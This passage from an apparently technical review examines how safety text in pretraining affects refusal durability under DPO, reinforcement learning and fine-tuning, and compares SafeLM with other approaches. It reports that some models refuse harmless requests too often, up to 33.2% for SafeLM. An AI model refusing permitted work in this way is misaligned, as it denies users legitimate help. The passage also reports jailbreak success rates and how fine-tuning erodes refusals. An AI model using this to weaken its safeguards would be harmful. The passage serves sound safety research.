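So the 10,000-step result is not a fair standard for judging labels. A developer who wants a model to recognise abuse and discuss it sensibly can't delete everything about abuse from the training data. But an open-weight developer has good reason to prefer deletion for a narrow body of dangerous knowledge, because a model trained on labelled text still contains what the attacker wants.

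### Safety text at the very end of pretraining

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied the last text a model is trained on before post-training. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: general web pages, differently filtered web pages, discussion of how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational material. All six copies then received the same instruction training, which included some refusals, followed by DPO on general preference data.

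After instruction training, the copies refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. DPO then reduced refusals in all of them, but by different amounts. If $R$ is the share of harmful requests that a copy refuses, the protection from safety text is

$$\big(R_{\text{web}}^{\text{before}}-R_{\text{web}}^{\text{after}}\big)-\big(R_{\text{safety}}^{\text{before}}-R_{\text{safety}}^{\text{after}}\big),$$

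where "before" and "after" refer to DPO. The web copy lost 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy 24.0, so the protection was 8.2 points. A standard safety test between the two stages would have missed this difference.

The two copies also differed after reinforcement learning, as they had after DPO. The researchers trained both to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

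The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and criticism or revision of those drafts. It had no special tokens, but it still paired bad text with a judgment. None of the other five kinds of text protected refusals as consistently. The discussion of how AI should behave contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, yet it did not protect refusals consistently. The benefit may therefore come from seeing bad text together with criticism of it, whether or not that criticism is a tag.

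Refusal also held up better under DPO when the safety text came last. In another experiment, two copies trained on the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. On three sets of harmful requests, refusal under DPO fell by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points in the copy that finished with safety text, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points in the copy that finished with web text. The amount of data alone can't easily explain this difference, since it was the same for both copies.

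The protection faded when the model had more pretraining behind it:

| Pretraining before the final 500 million tokens | Final text as a share of earlier pretraining | Protection under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The first figure is a little higher than the 8.2 above because it includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text. The second is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three runs.

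Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to safety text's shrinking share of the training data. Their evidence comes from shortening the final safety text at the 49-billion-token point, where 50 million tokens still had a clear effect and 5 million had almost none. But shortening the text also reduces the absolute amount of safety data, and a model trained on trillions of tokens may differ in other ways. A fairer test at 4 trillion tokens would restore the 1% share by using about 40 billion tokens of safety text. Until someone runs that test, the 9.1-point result is weak evidence about fully pretrained models.

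It is also unclear how much safety the method preserved beyond a general tendency to refuse. The researchers counted refusals by looking for set phrases near the start of each reply. The safety copy also refused harmless requests more often, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' replies were.

### Why SafeLM seemed more durable

After fine-tuning on arithmetic, SafeLM was clearly safer than a model with standard pretraining, but Minder and colleagues' early reflections gave no clear protection after chemistry training. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this apparent conflict.

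Decoding explains a large part of the difference, since nearly half of SafeLM's advantage came from SafeBeam and the models with reflections used no comparable decoding method. With ordinary decoding, SafeLM's rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%, which is not very different from a rise from 2% to between 20% and 60%.

Differences in scoring rules may exaggerate the gap between those figures. On their jailbreak tests, Minder and colleagues generally counted an attack as successful if any of five replies was harmful. If they scored the direct requests the same way and the five replies were independent, a reported rate of 20% would mean that a single reply was harmful about 4% of the time, and a reported rate of 60% would mean about 17%. Replies to the same request are not independent, so the true single-reply rates are probably higher. But the rule could still raise a rate substantially. Under the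 same independence assumption, it would raise SafeLM's 23.0% to 73%. The scoring rule cannot explain why early reflections failed to help, because Minder and colleagues applied the same test to all their models.

The fine-tuning data could explain that failure. Chemistry lessons train a model to give full technical explanations, which are closer than school arithmetic to the answers that many harmful requests require. They may therefore weaken refusals more and leave a smaller difference between models. The content of further training seems to matter more than the amount, since Tice and colleagues' 728 million tokens of familiar material changed very little, although they measured choices between options, not refusals. Fine-tuning the models with reflections and SafeLM on both arithmetic and chemistry would settle much of this.

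SafeLM's pretraining also included refusal dialogues, which resemble the test more closely than reflections do, since reflections mostly express a view about a document. Pretraining on refusals may simply make refusals last longer than pretraining on opinions does. But when Minder and colleagues expanded the reflections to include reasons for refusing, the model became easier to jailbreak, which counts against this explanation.

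They also tested the finished SafeLM model without further training. It resisted jailbreaks better than their 1.7-billion-parameter models, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for theirs. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused only 17.3% of harmless requests, but attacks succeeded more often. Some of the finished model's resistance therefore came from its post-training and from a general tendency to refuse.

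Values may seem more durable than refusals partly because researchers tested them differently. In both studies where an early advantage survived harmless training, models chose between set options, whereas the refusals that disappeared were in text the models wrote themselves. A model can keep a slight preference for the better option while its written replies change completely. Asking the models to write out what they would do in the dilemmas, before and after the chemistry training, would show how much of the contrast comes from the type of test.

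In all of these explanations, the label matters little under ordinary decoding, and Maini and colleagues have not shown that the tags help there.
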